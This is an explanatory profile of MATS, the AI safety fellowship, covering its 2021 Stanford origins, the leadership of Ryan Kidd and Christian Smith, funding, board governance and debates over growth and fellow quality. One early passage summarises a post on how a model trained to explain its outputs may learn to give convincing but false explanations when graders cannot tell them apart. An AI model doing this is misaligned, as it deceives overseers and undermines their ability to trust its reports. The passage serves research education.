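# Who runs MATS: Ryan Kidd, Christian Smith and the leadership of the AI safety fellowship

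## Starting the program at Stanford and handing it over, 2021–2023

MATS is a nonprofit that trains people to do research on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence. Its name stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security, and originally stood for ML (machine learning) Alignment Theory Scholars. MATS pairs each participant, called a fellow, with a mentor, an established researcher who supervises the fellow's project. It also covers housing, meals, travel and computing. According to *MATS Winter 2027 applications are now open*, the program has 631 alumni, and the next cohort will work for twelve weeks, from January 19 to April 10, 2027, mostly in Berkeley and London. Fellows will receive a stipend of $6,400 a month and may be able to continue for another six to twelve months. Applicants choose among seven tracks: empirical research, theory, strategy and forecasting, policy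 and governance, systems security, founding and field-building (starting and running organizations for the field), and biosecurity.

Three other people started MATS at Stanford University in late 2021. Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith later ran it as co-directors for about four years. Since 2026, Kidd has been chief executive and Smith chief operating officer.

### The trial with one mentor

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) is a collaboration of Stanford faculty and students who work on global catastrophic risks. It began in May 2020, according to the EA Forum's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*. In December 2021, Oliver Zhang, Evan Hubinger and Victor Warlop announced in *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger* that SERI had spent the previous six weeks trying out a program to get more people working on alignment theory. By this they meant reasoning from first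 principles about how to make AI systems do what people intend, rather than running experiments on existing systems. Hubinger, an alignment researcher, was the only mentor.

The organizers recruited participants through AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online course run by a group in Cambridge, England. They asked the course's discussion leaders to name promising students, interviewed those students, and paid the ones they accepted for ten hours of work a week. Participants worked through Hubinger's reading list. Each then took one earlier piece of research from Hubinger's selection and wrote a "distillation and expansion" of it, a post that explains the original more clearly and extends its argument.

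One of these posts, *Introduction to inaccessible information*, explains the researcher Paul Christiano's idea that an AI model may contain information that an outsider cannot reliably get out of it. If developers train a model to explain its own outputs, and the people grading the explanations cannot tell true ones from convincing false ones, the model may learn to give the most convincing explanation, whether or not it is true. The post covers how this problem could arise and which proposals for building safe AI depend on solving it. It is a fair example of the work in the trial, where newcomers had to understand someone else's theoretical argument well enough to teach it.

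Hubinger judged every post and used it to decide who could go on to a two-month research project on a problem from his list. He alone was responsible for the curriculum, selection and supervision, while Zhang and Warlop organized the program. They already planned to add mentors and run another round in spring or summer 2022.

### How Kidd and Smith came in

Kidd says he was one of the first participants. In a February 2026 interview with the podcast Into AI Safety, he described a pilot of five people, all from the Cambridge course, who did two-month projects after a six-week, part-time reading group. His account closely matches the 2021 announcement, except possibly in the number of participants. The organizers expected ten to fifteen posts from the trial, which suggests about that many writers. Kidd was probably counting only those who reached the research phase.

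The other support for the claim is weaker. Nathan Labenz listed Kidd among the program's alumni when introducing him on the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, but Labenz may well have learned this from Kidd or MATS. Kidd's biography on the MATS site is also consistent with the claim, since it mentions independent alignment research for SERI before he led the program. Nothing contradicts Kidd's account, and there is little reason to doubt it.

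Before this, Kidd had been a physicist. He did a PhD at the University of Queensland in Australia and spent several years organizing the university's group for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. He had held leadership roles in the Scouts but had never managed people professionally. During the pilot he traveled to Berkeley, met the organizers and gave them a list of recommendations for running the program. They responded by inviting him to help run the next one.

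On April 27, 2022, Kidd, Warlop and Oliver Z (2022), in *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, invited applications for the second cohort ("Oliver Z" is Zhang). Prospective mentors and organizers were to write to Warlop's Stanford address. The program now had six mentors, including Hubinger, and it ran in three stages: four weeks of part-time reading, a two-week trial with a mentor, and eight weeks of full research in Berkeley.

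Kidd chose the mentors for this round. He told Into AI Safety that he picked people whose writing had influenced him or who worked in the same Berkeley offices, and that he later thought this was an arbitrary way to steer a research field.

By October 8, 2022, Smith had replaced Zhang in the bylines. Kidd, Warlop and Smith (2022), in *SERI MATS Program*, called for applicants to a third cohort, this time with seventeen mentors. The handover from Zhang to Smith therefore happened between late April and early October 2022. The Org's *Christian Smith*, an entry in a directory of company staff, dates Smith's arrival to June 2022, about when the second cohort began its reading. A staff directory is not strong evidence on its own, but the date fits the bylines.

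Smith had a more operational background. According to his MATS biography, he studied particle physics and pedagogy at Stanford, did research at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and then worked in operations at several organizations and ran educational programs. According to The Org, he also coordinated events for the Centre for Effective Altruism. How he heard of the job and who hired him are not public. Kidd says only that Smith joined shortly after the original organizers began to leave.

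Zhang left to found the Center for AI Safety with the researcher Dan Hendrycks, and was still its chief operating officer in early 2026, according to Kidd. Hendrycks was one of the seventeen mentors in the October call, which suggests that the break was not bitter, at least on his side. Warlop stayed to help run one more program, and he overlapped with Smith, since his name is on the October call. It is unclear where Warlop went after that. Hubinger never ran the program day to day, so he had less to hand over, and he continued as one of many mentors.

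The three documents are consistent with Kidd's account, although bylines show only who signed a call, and people can do a great deal of work without signing one. Over about ten months the people in charge changed almost completely, with Kidd as the link between the old group and the new one. In the winter of 2023–24, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues reported on a cohort of 63 fellows and 20 mentors. The report's eight authors included Kidd and Smith but none of the three people who had announced the trial.

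### Who held the money

Throughout this period MATS was not a legal entity, so it could not sign a grant agreement or employ anyone. *SERI MATS Program*, the October 2022 call, told applicants that "SERI itself cannot provide any funding". Projects in this position usually rely on fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity accepts and holds grants for the project, pays its bills and takes legal responsibility for it, while the project's leaders decide what work to do.

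The sponsor was the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that specializes in helping university groups with things that are hard to get through their own university, according to a grant record in Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2023). BERI handled the finances from the first trial onward.

Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. It paid through BERI, Conjecture (a London AI company) and, from the third cohort on, AI Safety Support, a nonprofit that helps people into the field. Conjecture had a narrower role, closer to a host than to a fiscal sponsor. Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture* (2022) specifies office space and operations support for fellows who had started in Berkeley and were continuing in London, and its *Conjecture* (2023) records a second, smaller grant for the same purpose.

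| Program | Recipient | Amount | Record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First (2021–22) | BERI | $195,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Second (summer 2022) | BERI | $1,008,127 | Open Philanthropy |
| London extension, October 2022 | Conjecture | $457,380 | Open Philanthropy |
| Third (winter 2022–23) | BERI | $2,047,268 | Open Philanthropy |
| Third (winter 2022–23) | AI Safety Support | $1,538,000 | Open Philanthropy |
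| London extension, April 2023 | Conjecture | $245,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Fourth (summer 2023) | BERI | $428,942 | Open Philanthropy |
| Fourth (summer 2023) | AI Safety Support | $1,240,840 | Longterm Wiki |

These grants total about $7.2 million. The first dates from November 2021, before Kidd or Smith helped run the program, so the original organizers had already secured support from the funder that would matter most. Funding rose steeply afterwards. For the third cohort, BERI and AI Safety Support together received about $3.6 million, about eighteen times the amount for the first.

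More participants explain much of that increase, but probably not all of it. Kidd recalls about 30 participants in the second program and funding for 60 in the third. That works out to roughly $34,000 per person for the second cohort and $60,000 for the third, excluding the London extensions. These figures are rough because Kidd was speaking from memory, the grants may have covered staff and offices as well as fellows, and Open Philanthropy was not the only funder. The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grantmaker, paid the third cohort's stipends of $6,000 for the training stage and $16,000 for the research stage. Still, the program seems to have become more expensive per person as it grew.

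Kidd says MATS never took money from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose charitable fund was paying for many AI safety projects in 2022. FTX went bankrupt that November, and some groups it had supported then faced demands to return their grants. Kidd told Into AI Safety that MATS was one of the few field-building projects from that summer to survive.

Because MATS was a fiscally sponsored project in these years, it filed no annual return of its own. Donors have to trace its spending through its sponsors' accounts, which also cover their other projects. The arrangement also meant that Kidd and Smith ran a program with a seven-figure budget while other organizations held the money and the legal responsibility.

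The Stanford connection ended soon after. Open Philanthropy described every grant for the first four cohorts as support for a collaboration with SERI. Its next grant to BERI, of $2,641,368, was for a collaboration with AI Safety Support on the "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars" program, and the description no longer mentioned SERI. That grant followed one in June 2023, so MATS stopped being a Stanford project sometime after that month. It later became an independent nonprofit.

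### Whether Kidd and Smith are co-founders

MATS now calls both men co-founders, a title that seems to be new. As of February 2026, *Christian Smith* on the MATS site listed him as co-founder of the London Initiative for Safe AI, a research centre, but only as co-executive director of MATS. Kidd wrote "I co-lead MATS Research" in *About* on his personal website, without saying he had founded it. His forum profile, *Ryan Kidd*, lists him as "Co-Founder" and chief executive from 2026, but only as "Co-Executive Director" from 2022 to 2026.

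If MATS means the fellowship, the title is hard to defend. Zhang, Hubinger and Warlop announced it, Kidd joined it as a participant, and Smith arrived when a second cohort was already under way. MATS can't easily treat the trial as mere prehistory either, because its own numbering starts there: Rocket and colleagues call the winter 2023–24 program the fifth, which is only right if the one under Hubinger was the first. Kidd's own words point the same way. In the Into AI Safety interview he mentioned Warlop and then Zhang, "the other co-founder", which most naturally means that those two were the founders. (He could conceivably have meant the other co-founder besides himself, but Warlop is the person he had just named.)

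The case for calling Kidd and Smith founders is that they were in charge when the program left Stanford and became a separate nonprofit. Zhang and Warlop had left by then. At the end of 2021, the program was a trial with one mentor, a $195,000 budget and no legal form, and people who turn a project into an organization often call themselves its founders. Someone could reasonably say that one group founded the fellowship and another founded the nonprofit that runs it today.

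MATS probably intends that second reading, and under it the title is fair to both men. But the fellowship and the nonprofit share a name, so a reader who sees "Co-Founder of MATS" will likely assume that Kidd and Smith thought of the program, recruited its first mentor and raised its first grant. They did none of those things. Their work on the program began with the second cohort in 2022, which Kidd joined at the planning stage and Smith joined around the time it opened.

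## Dividing authority among executives, staff and board

Kidd and Smith led MATS with equal titles from 2022 until some time in 2026. They first called themselves co-directors. *AI Safety Fieldbuilding*, Kidd's June 2024 slides for a talk to the group ALIGN Japan, still lists him as "Co-Director, MATS". The charity's tax return for 2024 lists both men as co-executive directors. Nothing public suggests that their work changed with the title.

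### From two directors to one chief executive

The more important change came in 2026, when Kidd became chief executive and president and Smith became chief operating officer. The Cognitive Revolution had introduced Kidd as co-executive director in January, and he used the same title on an episode of Into AI Safety that his *Talks & Presentations* dates to February 1. A copy of the MATS team page from March 20, included in Longterm Wiki's *MATS Program Team*, still listed both men as co-executive directors. By October 7, Kidd's forum profile showed his new title.

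The change therefore most likely happened between late March and early October 2026. It could have come slightly earlier, since organizations are often slow to update their websites.

MATS does not seem to have announced or explained the change. Kidd and Smith may have proposed it, or the board or a funder may have asked for it. There is no public sign of a dispute, and Smith stayed on in a senior post.

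The usual arguments for and against shared leadership apply to any organization, so they can only suggest what MATS gained or lost from it. Two directors can divide a job that is too big for one person, cover each other's absences and catch each other's mistakes. This works best while the organization is small enough for everyone to know which director to ask. When the two disagree, someone else has to decide, and a part-time board may take weeks. The board may also struggle to tell which director was responsible for poor results.

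A single chief executive makes both of those problems easier. Staff know who has the last word, and the board has one person to appoint, assess and, if necessary, replace. But the chief executive has no equal inside the organization who can refuse a bad decision, so the board has to do more of the checking.

Growth is probably the best explanation, since the staff more than doubled between 2024 and late 2026. The new titles may also have formalized a division that already existed. In its 2024 return, MATS named Smith as its principal officer and as the person who kept its books, which fits his background in operations. Kidd did much of the public speaking. He lists eight talks, panels and podcasts between September 2023 and February 2026, six of them about MATS or building the field. It is unclear which decisions the two men made together before 2026, and which of those Kidd can now make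 alone.

### A new name, a US charity and a British company

The program also changed its name in this period. MATS still used the original name in its 2024 return, with an ampersand added after "Alignment". Kidd was using the current name by October 2026, and the Alignment Forum page on the program uses it too. MATS does not appear to have published its reasons for this change either. The old name no longer described the program well, since theory is now only one of seven tracks and MATS calls its participants fellows. Donors still deal with the same legal entity, MATS Research Inc.

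MATS formed that corporation in 2023, while BERI was still its fiscal sponsor. According to MATS's *Financial Transparency*, the sponsorship lasted until 2024. For 2023 the new corporation filed only a 990-N, a short electronic notice for charities that take in very little money, and it started 2024 with a zero balance. BERI then sent it $1,000 on January 29, 2024, probably to test the transfer, and $499,000 four days later. Two payments of $500,000 followed in May and June.

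The corporation is a public charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, so it pays no income tax on donations and US donors can deduct their gifts. The main change for Kidd and Smith was that, since 2024, they have answered to MATS's own board rather than BERI's.

Donors can check MATS's 2024 tax return against the donations listed on its website. The cash gifts listed for 2024 total $6,248,394. According to Siviq, a website that republishes tax data on US charities, MATS reported $6,308,393 in revenue for the year and was still owed $60,000 at the end of it. The listed gifts plus the $60,000 come within a dollar of the reported revenue, which is good evidence that the public list is complete for that year.

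Charity Navigator's *MATS RESEARCH INC* gives no star rating because the evaluator has not received the public data it requires. This is unsurprising for a charity with such a short filing history, and it is not a mark against MATS.

In 2024 MATS had one office in Europe, with two employees and $133,191 in spending, but reported no related organizations. It now has a British subsidiary, MATS Research UK Ltd, a private company limited by guarantee. This kind of company has members rather than shareholders. They promise to pay a fixed sum if it fails, and can normally appoint and remove its directors. MATS Research Inc. is the only member, so the US board ultimately controls the subsidiary.

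MATS does not say when it set up its UK operation. A London employee who joined in July 2026 led the introduction of British benefits and pensions, so MATS was probably still establishing itself as a UK employer that summer. At least thirteen staff biographies now mention a post in London or the UK.

### The board in 2024 and now

MATS reported three voting directors for 2024: Joshua Jacobson, Michael Aird and Abigail Olvera. All three were unpaid and worked about an hour a week. MATS classed them all as independent, which for tax purposes roughly means that the charity does not employ them or do significant business with them or their families. Kidd and Smith were officers but had no vote on the board.

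This gave the board clearly more formal authority than the executives. MATS had no members who could elect or overrule directors, so no one had authority over the three directors. The bylaws, which MATS publishes on its transparency page, govern how directors choose their successors.

The board has since changed, and its current members are very probably Aird, Olvera, Connor Campbell and Buck Shlegeris. Their biographies come last on the November 2026 team page, and all four have their main jobs elsewhere. Only Aird's biography mentions a seat on the MATS board, but Olvera was already a director in 2024, and there is no other obvious reason to list Campbell and Shlegeris with them.

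| Person | Role in 2024 | On the team page, November 2026 | Work elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joshua Jacobson | Director and president | No | Not given |
| Michael Aird | Director and secretary | Yes | AI program director at Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaker |
| Abigail Olvera | Director and treasurer | Yes | Founder and executive director of DC Abundance; former US diplomat |
| Connor Campbell | None reported | Yes | Chief executive of Hadrian Biodefence; chair of BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses |
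| Buck Shlegeris | None reported | Yes | Chief executive of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization |

There is no public information on when or why Jacobson left. He was unpaid and worked an hour a week as president, so he was presumably chairing the board rather than running the organization. Kidd is now president, but the title probably means something different. It is unclear who chairs the board today. Kidd's forum profile lists board seats at two other organizations and none at MATS, so he is probably still not a director.

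The new members know the field better than most charity directors could. Shlegeris can judge whether a research project is good, and Campbell has built companies and oversees another AI safety training organization. Their expertise is useful because the chief executive no longer has a colleague of equal rank. MATS lists about $20.9 million in cash gifts for 2025, more than three times the 2024 total, so the board also has much more money to oversee. If each director still gives an hour a week, that is very little time for an organization of this size.

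### Pay and financial oversight

MATS paid Kidd $123,879 and Smith $112,551 in 2024. Kidd earned about 10 percent more although both had the same title and reported 40-hour weeks, and the reason is not public. Nobody else at MATS earned more than $100,000. Neither salary is high for a chief executive in the San Francisco Bay Area. Kidd's is about $10,300 a month, compared with the $6,400 that fellows will receive in the winter 2027 cohort. The salaries may cover less than a full year's work, if BERI was still paying some of the program's costs early in 2024.

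According to the return, the board or a compensation committee must approve the terms of pay before the first payment. MATS also reported that independent people had reviewed executive pay, compared it with pay elsewhere and recorded their decision. Those are the right safeguards, though only the minutes would show how seriously the board had discussed the figures. The 2026 return, due in 2027, will be the first to cover Kidd's pay as chief executive.

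Outside accountants audited the 2024 accounts, but no committee was responsible for overseeing the audit. The board had only three directors, so all of them could have overseen it together. The directors did not receive a complete copy of the tax return before MATS filed it, and a co-executive director approved the final version. US law doesn't require a charity to show its board the return, but doing so would be better practice, because the return covers the executives' pay and the board's independence, and the directors are best placed to notice a mistake in either.

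### The staff

On November 19, 2026, the MATS team page had biographies of 71 staff, including Kidd and Smith. MATS reported 27 employees for 2024. The comparison is rough, because the 2024 figure includes everyone who worked there at any point in the year and may leave out the two people in Europe, but the staff has more than doubled in under two years.

At least 28 of the 71 are research managers, who coach fellows and support mentors. One previously analyzed data for the Seattle Mariners baseball team, another was an actuary for ten years, and a third served as a US diplomat in Asia, Africa and Europe. Several did research in physics or neuroscience.

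Laura Vaughan leads the research team. She is responsible for how well fellows do and for distributing research resources among them. She joined at the end of 2022, a few months after Smith, having studied physics and co-founded a startup that worked on freezing stem cells. Juan Gil, who previously organized effective altruism and AI safety groups in Boston, leads the program team, which selects fellows and mentors, analyzes the program's impact and works on strategy. Jim Chapman leads operations. A separate community team looks after fellows' well-being, and other leads handle computing, security, and communications and marketing.

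MATS has recruited experienced managers from outside AI safety for some of its newer functions. Michele McDuff, the head of people, spent her career in human resources at companies such as Kaia Health. The senior finance specialist was previously chief financial officer of the Wildlife Conservation Network. A former operations and people executive at Monzo and Snyk, two British technology companies, has the biography directly after Smith's, which suggests another senior appointment.

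These choices fit a view Kidd expressed in a comment on the EA Forum. He wrote that many jobs in areas such as finance, human resources and legal work do not require specialist AI safety skills or a deep commitment to the mission, but that leadership roles benefit greatly from that commitment. He added that MATS hires about 2 percent of applicants for operations roles.

Two senior posts are temporary. A former research manager with a PhD in cognitive neuroscience is interim scientific director, though it is not clear from their biographies how that job differs from Vaughan's. Matthew Wearden, the interim head of growth, was the second person MATS employed in the UK. He built up the London office and is also a director of the British subsidiary. These appointments cover research direction and expansion, two of the areas where mistakes would do the most damage, although temporary appointments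 are common in an organization growing this quickly.

MATS does not publish a chart of who reports to whom. A natural guess is that the operations, finance and people teams report to Smith, and research and program to Kidd. The chief of staff, who spent a decade building research teams at Uber, presumably coordinates between them. With 71 people at MATS, Kidd and Smith must rely on team heads such as Vaughan, Gil and Chapman for most daily decisions, so judging the leadership today also means judging those team heads.

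Gil's team both selects the fellows and analyzes the program's impact, so it has an interest in the results looking good. Combining the two jobs does help selectors learn more quickly which applicants did well. But Kidd wrote that independent analysis by a capable team is "obviously to be preferred" to analysis by an organization or its funders. He added that such a team would need expertise in AI safety strategy, which is hard to hire.

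### When someone has a stake in a decision

The conflict-of-interest policy that MATS described in its 2024 return mainly concerns money. A person with an actual or potential financial interest in a decision must disclose it to the board or a committee and then leave the meeting. The others decide whether there is a conflict. If there is, they may look for alternatives to the proposed deal. If they find nothing better, they decide whether the deal is fair, reasonable and in the organization's best interest. Anyone who fails to disclose a conflict may face disciplinary action. MATS also reported that it requires annual disclosures and monitors compliance.

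The procedure closely follows a sample policy that the Internal Revenue Service publishes for new charities. It would work well for an ordinary case, such as a director whose company wants to sell services to MATS.

Many conflicts of interest in AI safety arise because the same people run, fund and advise each other's organizations. Campbell helps supervise Kidd at MATS and also serves with him on the board of LISA, the London research centre that Kidd and Smith co-founded. This probably does not affect Campbell's independence for tax purposes, but it might make it harder for him to criticize Kidd or vote to replace him. Shlegeris would have a stake in decisions about choosing mentors or placing fellows whenever Redwood Research was involved.

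Aird's case is milder. His employer makes grants in AI safety but is not among the donors that MATS lists for 2024 and 2025, although its money could have reached MATS through an intermediary. Wearden is a director of the British arm of Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models and so might want to hire the researchers MATS trains.

None of this is evidence that anyone has acted improperly. A board without such ties would probably know much less about AI safety, and MATS would be worse off. But because of these ties, the directors have to apply the policy more broadly than its financial wording requires.

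Kidd seems willing to do that in his own case. He wrote that he would fund an independent evaluator of AI safety charities if it were not for the "obvious COI" (conflict of interest), since the evaluator would presumably assess MATS. MATS publishes its conflict-of-interest and whistleblower policies on its transparency page but, like most charities, does not publish the disclosures that directors and staff make. A donor with a specific concern would have to ask MATS how the board handled it.

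## Deciding whom to train and how fast to grow

Kidd has made nearly all the public arguments for MATS's strategy, giving the interviews and signing the forum posts alone. Smith's opinions on most of these questions are not public, but Smith did co-sign the report on the winter 2023–24 cohort, which includes some plans for choosing mentors.

### Backing many research agendas at once

Kidd compared MATS to an index fund in a January 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution. Researchers disagree about what will make advanced AI safe, so MATS supports mentors with very different approaches instead of betting on a few. Kidd thinks the field has too often crowded into whichever agenda looked best at the time. Many agendas also depend on one another, so backing only the favorite could fail for lack of supporting work.

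By his rough count, 27 percent of the program was then working on evaluations (tests of what AI models can do and how they behave) and 26 percent on interpretability (the study of how models work internally). Another 18 percent worked on overseeing and controlling AI systems, 12 percent on the theory of agents and cooperation, 10 percent on governance and 9 percent on security.

A committee of 20 to 40 senior researchers, strategists and heads of organizations largely determines this mix by rating the people who apply to be mentors. MATS then adds some "diversity picks" because Kidd suspects that the committee as a whole may be biased. In the winter 2023–24 report, Rocket and colleagues had announced plans to create an advisory board on mentor selection and to move away from interpretability, which then dominated the program. Governance remains a small part of the program, partly because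 the committee has tended to rate governance researchers low and partly because other programs already specialize in it.

The index-fund comparison also shows a weakness of this approach. An index fund holds the most of whatever investors already value highly, and a committee of established leaders will probably favor research that such leaders already like. A commenter named Jeremy made a harsher version of this complaint under Kidd's 2025 forum post *AI safety undervalues founders*, writing that MATS had dropped nearly all the mentors focused on real problems and now had many working on "useless but easy problems". Kidd replied that this referred to two mentors, and that the decision was difficult and drew on feedback from past fellows and on the committee, which included experts in the mentors' field.

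Jeremy accepted that account and called MATS "the most impressively well-run organisation that I've encountered", but did not think that deferring to a committee was a good excuse. MATS picks the committee, and Kidd conceded that this brings in some bias. It is less clear that Kidd should overrule the committee more often. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organization behind the forum LessWrong, thinks MATS's biggest problem is that almost nobody on its staff is a great researcher. If Habryka is right, the staff would probably make worse choices than the committee does.

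The portfolio also has to allow for different arrival dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. In January 2026 Kidd's central estimate was about 2033, which he took from the forecasting site Metaculus, with a 20 percent chance by 2028. He wanted the field to worry most about the earlier dates, since they leave the least time to prepare. He still thought research that would normally take decades was worth doing, because AI systems might later finish it quickly.

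Later in 2026 he wrote that "we only have a few years, on median" until AGI. That sounds sooner than 2033, but he gave no new date.

### Connectors, iterators, amplifiers and founders

In 2024 MATS surveyed 31 research leaders and hiring managers at AI safety organizations about the people they needed, and grouped those people into three types. Connectors turn theoretical arguments about AI risk into new lines of experiment. They often lead their own organizations, and few employers want to hire what Kidd called an "ideas guy". Iterators are the scientists and engineers who develop an existing line of research, and they make up most of the field. Amplifiers manage people and projects so that a research team can grow. Organizations with 10 to 30 employees wanted amplifiers most.

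Kidd expects AI to change these needs. Coding agents are taking over some of the iterators' technical work, which makes good managers relatively scarcer. In January he said employers still wanted iterators most overall, but that amplifiers would probably overtake them within a year or two. He acknowledged that this forecast depends on how fast AI improves. He had also suggested demand for connectors could rise once AI agents made theoretical ideas easier to test.

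Habryka doubts that the three types are real. He also argued that MATS comes under "huge amounts of pressure to produce line-worker talent" when large employers treat it as a hiring pipeline. The survey is open to the same complaint because it asked employers whom they wanted to hire, and employers can report a shortage of engineers more easily than a shortage of new ideas.

One MATS mentor saw signs of this pressure at a poster session, where they found most projects "shallow". The mentor said that deep work is hard to finish in three months, and that fellows' careers benefit most from projects that others can easily recognize as achievements. For their latest group, the mentor chose people who would be happy to sit and think for the whole program.

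In his post on founders, Kidd tried to widen the range of people the field values. He argued that AI safety gives researchers more status, more pay and better access to advisers than it gives people who start organizations, so potential founders go elsewhere. He disclosed a conflict of interest, since he runs an AI safety organization himself. His main evidence was that applications from fellows were growing 1.8-fold a year and applications from mentors 2.2-fold, while the number of people working in AI safety research was growing only 1.25-fold. He concluded that the field needed more organizations to absorb and train people.

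The figures show a gap, but a shortage of founders is only one possible cause. Employers may be rejecting people who are not yet good enough, an explanation Kidd himself offered about two months later.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher and longtime MATS mentor, objected that founders have to make hard judgments with little feedback and nobody to defer to. He generally recommends getting some experience in the field before founding an organization, and did not want to promote founding loudly to junior people. Kidd reminded Nanda that he had few papers and little mentoring experience when MATS first approached him, and called it "a bet I would take again". Nanda is a good example of a successful bet on someone inexperienced, but mentoring a few fellows is a much smaller risk than starting an organization.

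Kidd has since acted on his argument. One of the seven tracks open to applicants for winter 2027 is for founding and field-building, which was not among the tracks he listed in January 2026. *AI Safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* gives the change some independent support, because its author had the impression that leaders of AI safety organizations broadly agreed that the field neglects roles other than research. About 10 percent of MATS alumni had already founded something by late 2025, although Kidd thinks most of them were interested in doing so before they joined the program.

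### Growing without lowering standards

Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that MATS had doubled every year. He probably meant staff or spending, because the cohorts were growing by only about 40 percent a year, from about 30 fellows in summer 2022 to the 120 he planned for summer 2026. MATS also planned to go from two programs a year to three.

Kidd published his defense of growth, *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, in May 2023. Critics feared that programs like MATS would train more people than the field could employ, send some of them into work that makes AI more powerful, and fill the field with newcomers who were naive or copied their mentors' opinions. He called these "real and important concerns".

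On jobs, he answered that alumni had already started three teams, including Apollo Research, that could hire others, and that new funders and employers were likely to arrive. MATS required each fellow to write a plan saying which danger their project addressed and how it would help, in order to discourage copying.

On capabilities, meaning work that makes AI more powerful, Kidd argued that most fellows were graduate students in technical subjects who would have gone into machine learning anyway. He added that MATS advertised mainly within the AI safety community, paid less than an industry internship and required the background knowledge of an introductory course. He also estimated that one additional typical fellow working on safety was worth five to ten additional typical capabilities researchers. If the ratio is five, MATS would do net harm only if more than five in six fellows went into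 capabilities. But a fellow trained by leading researchers would probably contribute more to a frontier AI company than a typical capabilities researcher does, so the true threshold is likely to be lower.

Few alumni seem to go into capabilities work. In late 2025 Kidd estimated that about 2 percent did so at frontier companies, while 22 percent did safety work at for-profit companies. People disagree more about whether the 22 percent are a success. Someone who recruited for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute from 2018 to 2020 recalled that their most obvious effect on any participant was that one later quit a job to work on capabilities at OpenAI. Kidd admitted that some companies now hiring MATS alumni might come to look just as bad.

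He now accepts that safety and capabilities work are hard to separate. In January he said that "all safety work is capabilities work", because people make more use of systems that do what they want. Since he believes market pressure will lead someone to build AGI, he would rather make the competitive systems safer than keep safety researchers away from them. He also called the current race reckless and wanted governments to slow it down. His case for growth will seem much weaker to someone who thinks a halt is achievable.

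MATS has loosened some of its 2023 safeguards. By January 2026 it was sponsoring podcasts and NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Kidd also said that MATS gave little weight to broad knowledge of AI safety when selecting fellows, mostly because mentors did not ask for it, and that this might be a weakness if MATS did not help fellows build that knowledge later.

His attitude to dilution had also changed. In the founders post he wrote, "I confess that I don't really understand this concern", and argued that later-stage programs and grantmakers could simply keep their standards high. Habryka replied that growth attracts people who want money and status and learn to look like good candidates, which makes everyone harder to judge. He said it was "very very obvious" that the typical MATS participant had become worse over the last few cohorts, and claimed that half of them could not really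 explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival.

Kidd disagreed. MATS had accepted 33 percent of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 percent in summer 2025, or about 7 percent of those who completed every stage. He wrote that mentors' ratings of fellows, job placements and coding scores had all risen, though he had no charts ready to share. Habryka pointed out that the acceptance rate would also fall if more people were trying to game the process. The other measures are better evidence, but outsiders can't check them.

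A fellow who attended both the fourth and eighth cohorts guessed that "quality went down slightly". They remembered the fourth as having more very weak participants but also more who impressed them. They wrote that some people in the eighth seemed never to have thought about existential risk, although most were very concerned about it.

Much of this dispute is probably about what counts as quality. Kidd agreed that the share of strong connectors had fallen, though he thought their number had risen. He also thought it was good that fellows now spent more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy. Fellows could have become better at machine learning while getting worse at explaining why the work matters. That trend should encourage donors who mainly want more capable experimenters, but not those who share Habryka's priorities.

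### Speeding people up and measuring the effect

MATS mostly tries to speed up people who are already close to AI safety. Kidd explained why in early 2024, in response to *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)* (Holton and Yagudin, 2024), which the camp's organizers had commissioned. The camp puts people into project teams with a research mentor for a few weeks. Kidd objected to comparing its cost per new researcher with the cost of funding existing independent researchers, because the field needs both.

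Kidd wrote that training a researcher takes a long time and often requires an apprenticeship with one of a small number of mentors. At the time, MATS accepted about 15 percent of applicants, and he thought many of those it rejected were "very proficient researchers or engineers" with no better option. He expected that without MATS, they would move to a research hub on a grant and hope that a mentor answered their emails. He wanted evaluators to judge each program by how well it moved people from one stage of training to the next.

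An organizer of the camp agreed that the two programs serve different purposes but wrote of this model, "I reject this framework". They argued that careers are less orderly than a pipeline and that participants at very different stages can help one another. That is a fair criticism of the diagram, but it does not undermine Kidd's claim that mentors are scarce.

If MATS mainly gets people into AI safety sooner, its placement rate is weak evidence of its effect. Kidd said in January that 80 percent of 446 alumni had gone on to permanent work in the field, some of them as independent researchers on grants. Many might have done so without MATS, perhaps a year later. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited 17 programs and found that none had published a comparison with non-participants. MATS was one of the most transparent, but only 46 percent of alumni had answered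 its survey. Thirty percent said they would have come without a stipend, and people that motivated seem likely to have found another way into the field.

Kidd replied with older survey results. Of those who answered, 78 percent said their publication possibly or probably would not have happened without MATS, and 24 percent said the program had brought publication forward by at least a month. These answers are evidence of acceleration, but people are poor judges of what they would have done otherwise.

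Another commenter proposed a lottery. MATS would randomly admit some of the best applicants in one round, then follow both groups for several years, which would yield "insanely good data". Kidd gave three main reasons against it:

- With AGI possibly a few years away, even slightly worse fellows could be costly, especially if they wasted the time of the best mentors.
- Mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and MATS can't make them work with people they do not want.
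- The most important results, such as new organizations, take 6 to 18 months to appear.

His second reason is the strongest, though MATS could limit the lottery to applicants whom a mentor would gladly accept. The first depends on selectors being able to reliably tell strong applicants apart. Thomas-Walters cited a senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior colleagues, in which one of the two who later did best was first rated "below average". The 18-month wait is a reason to start the trial early. Kidd also set out the case for a trial, including the possibility that MATS was choosing fellows badly and could easily fix this.

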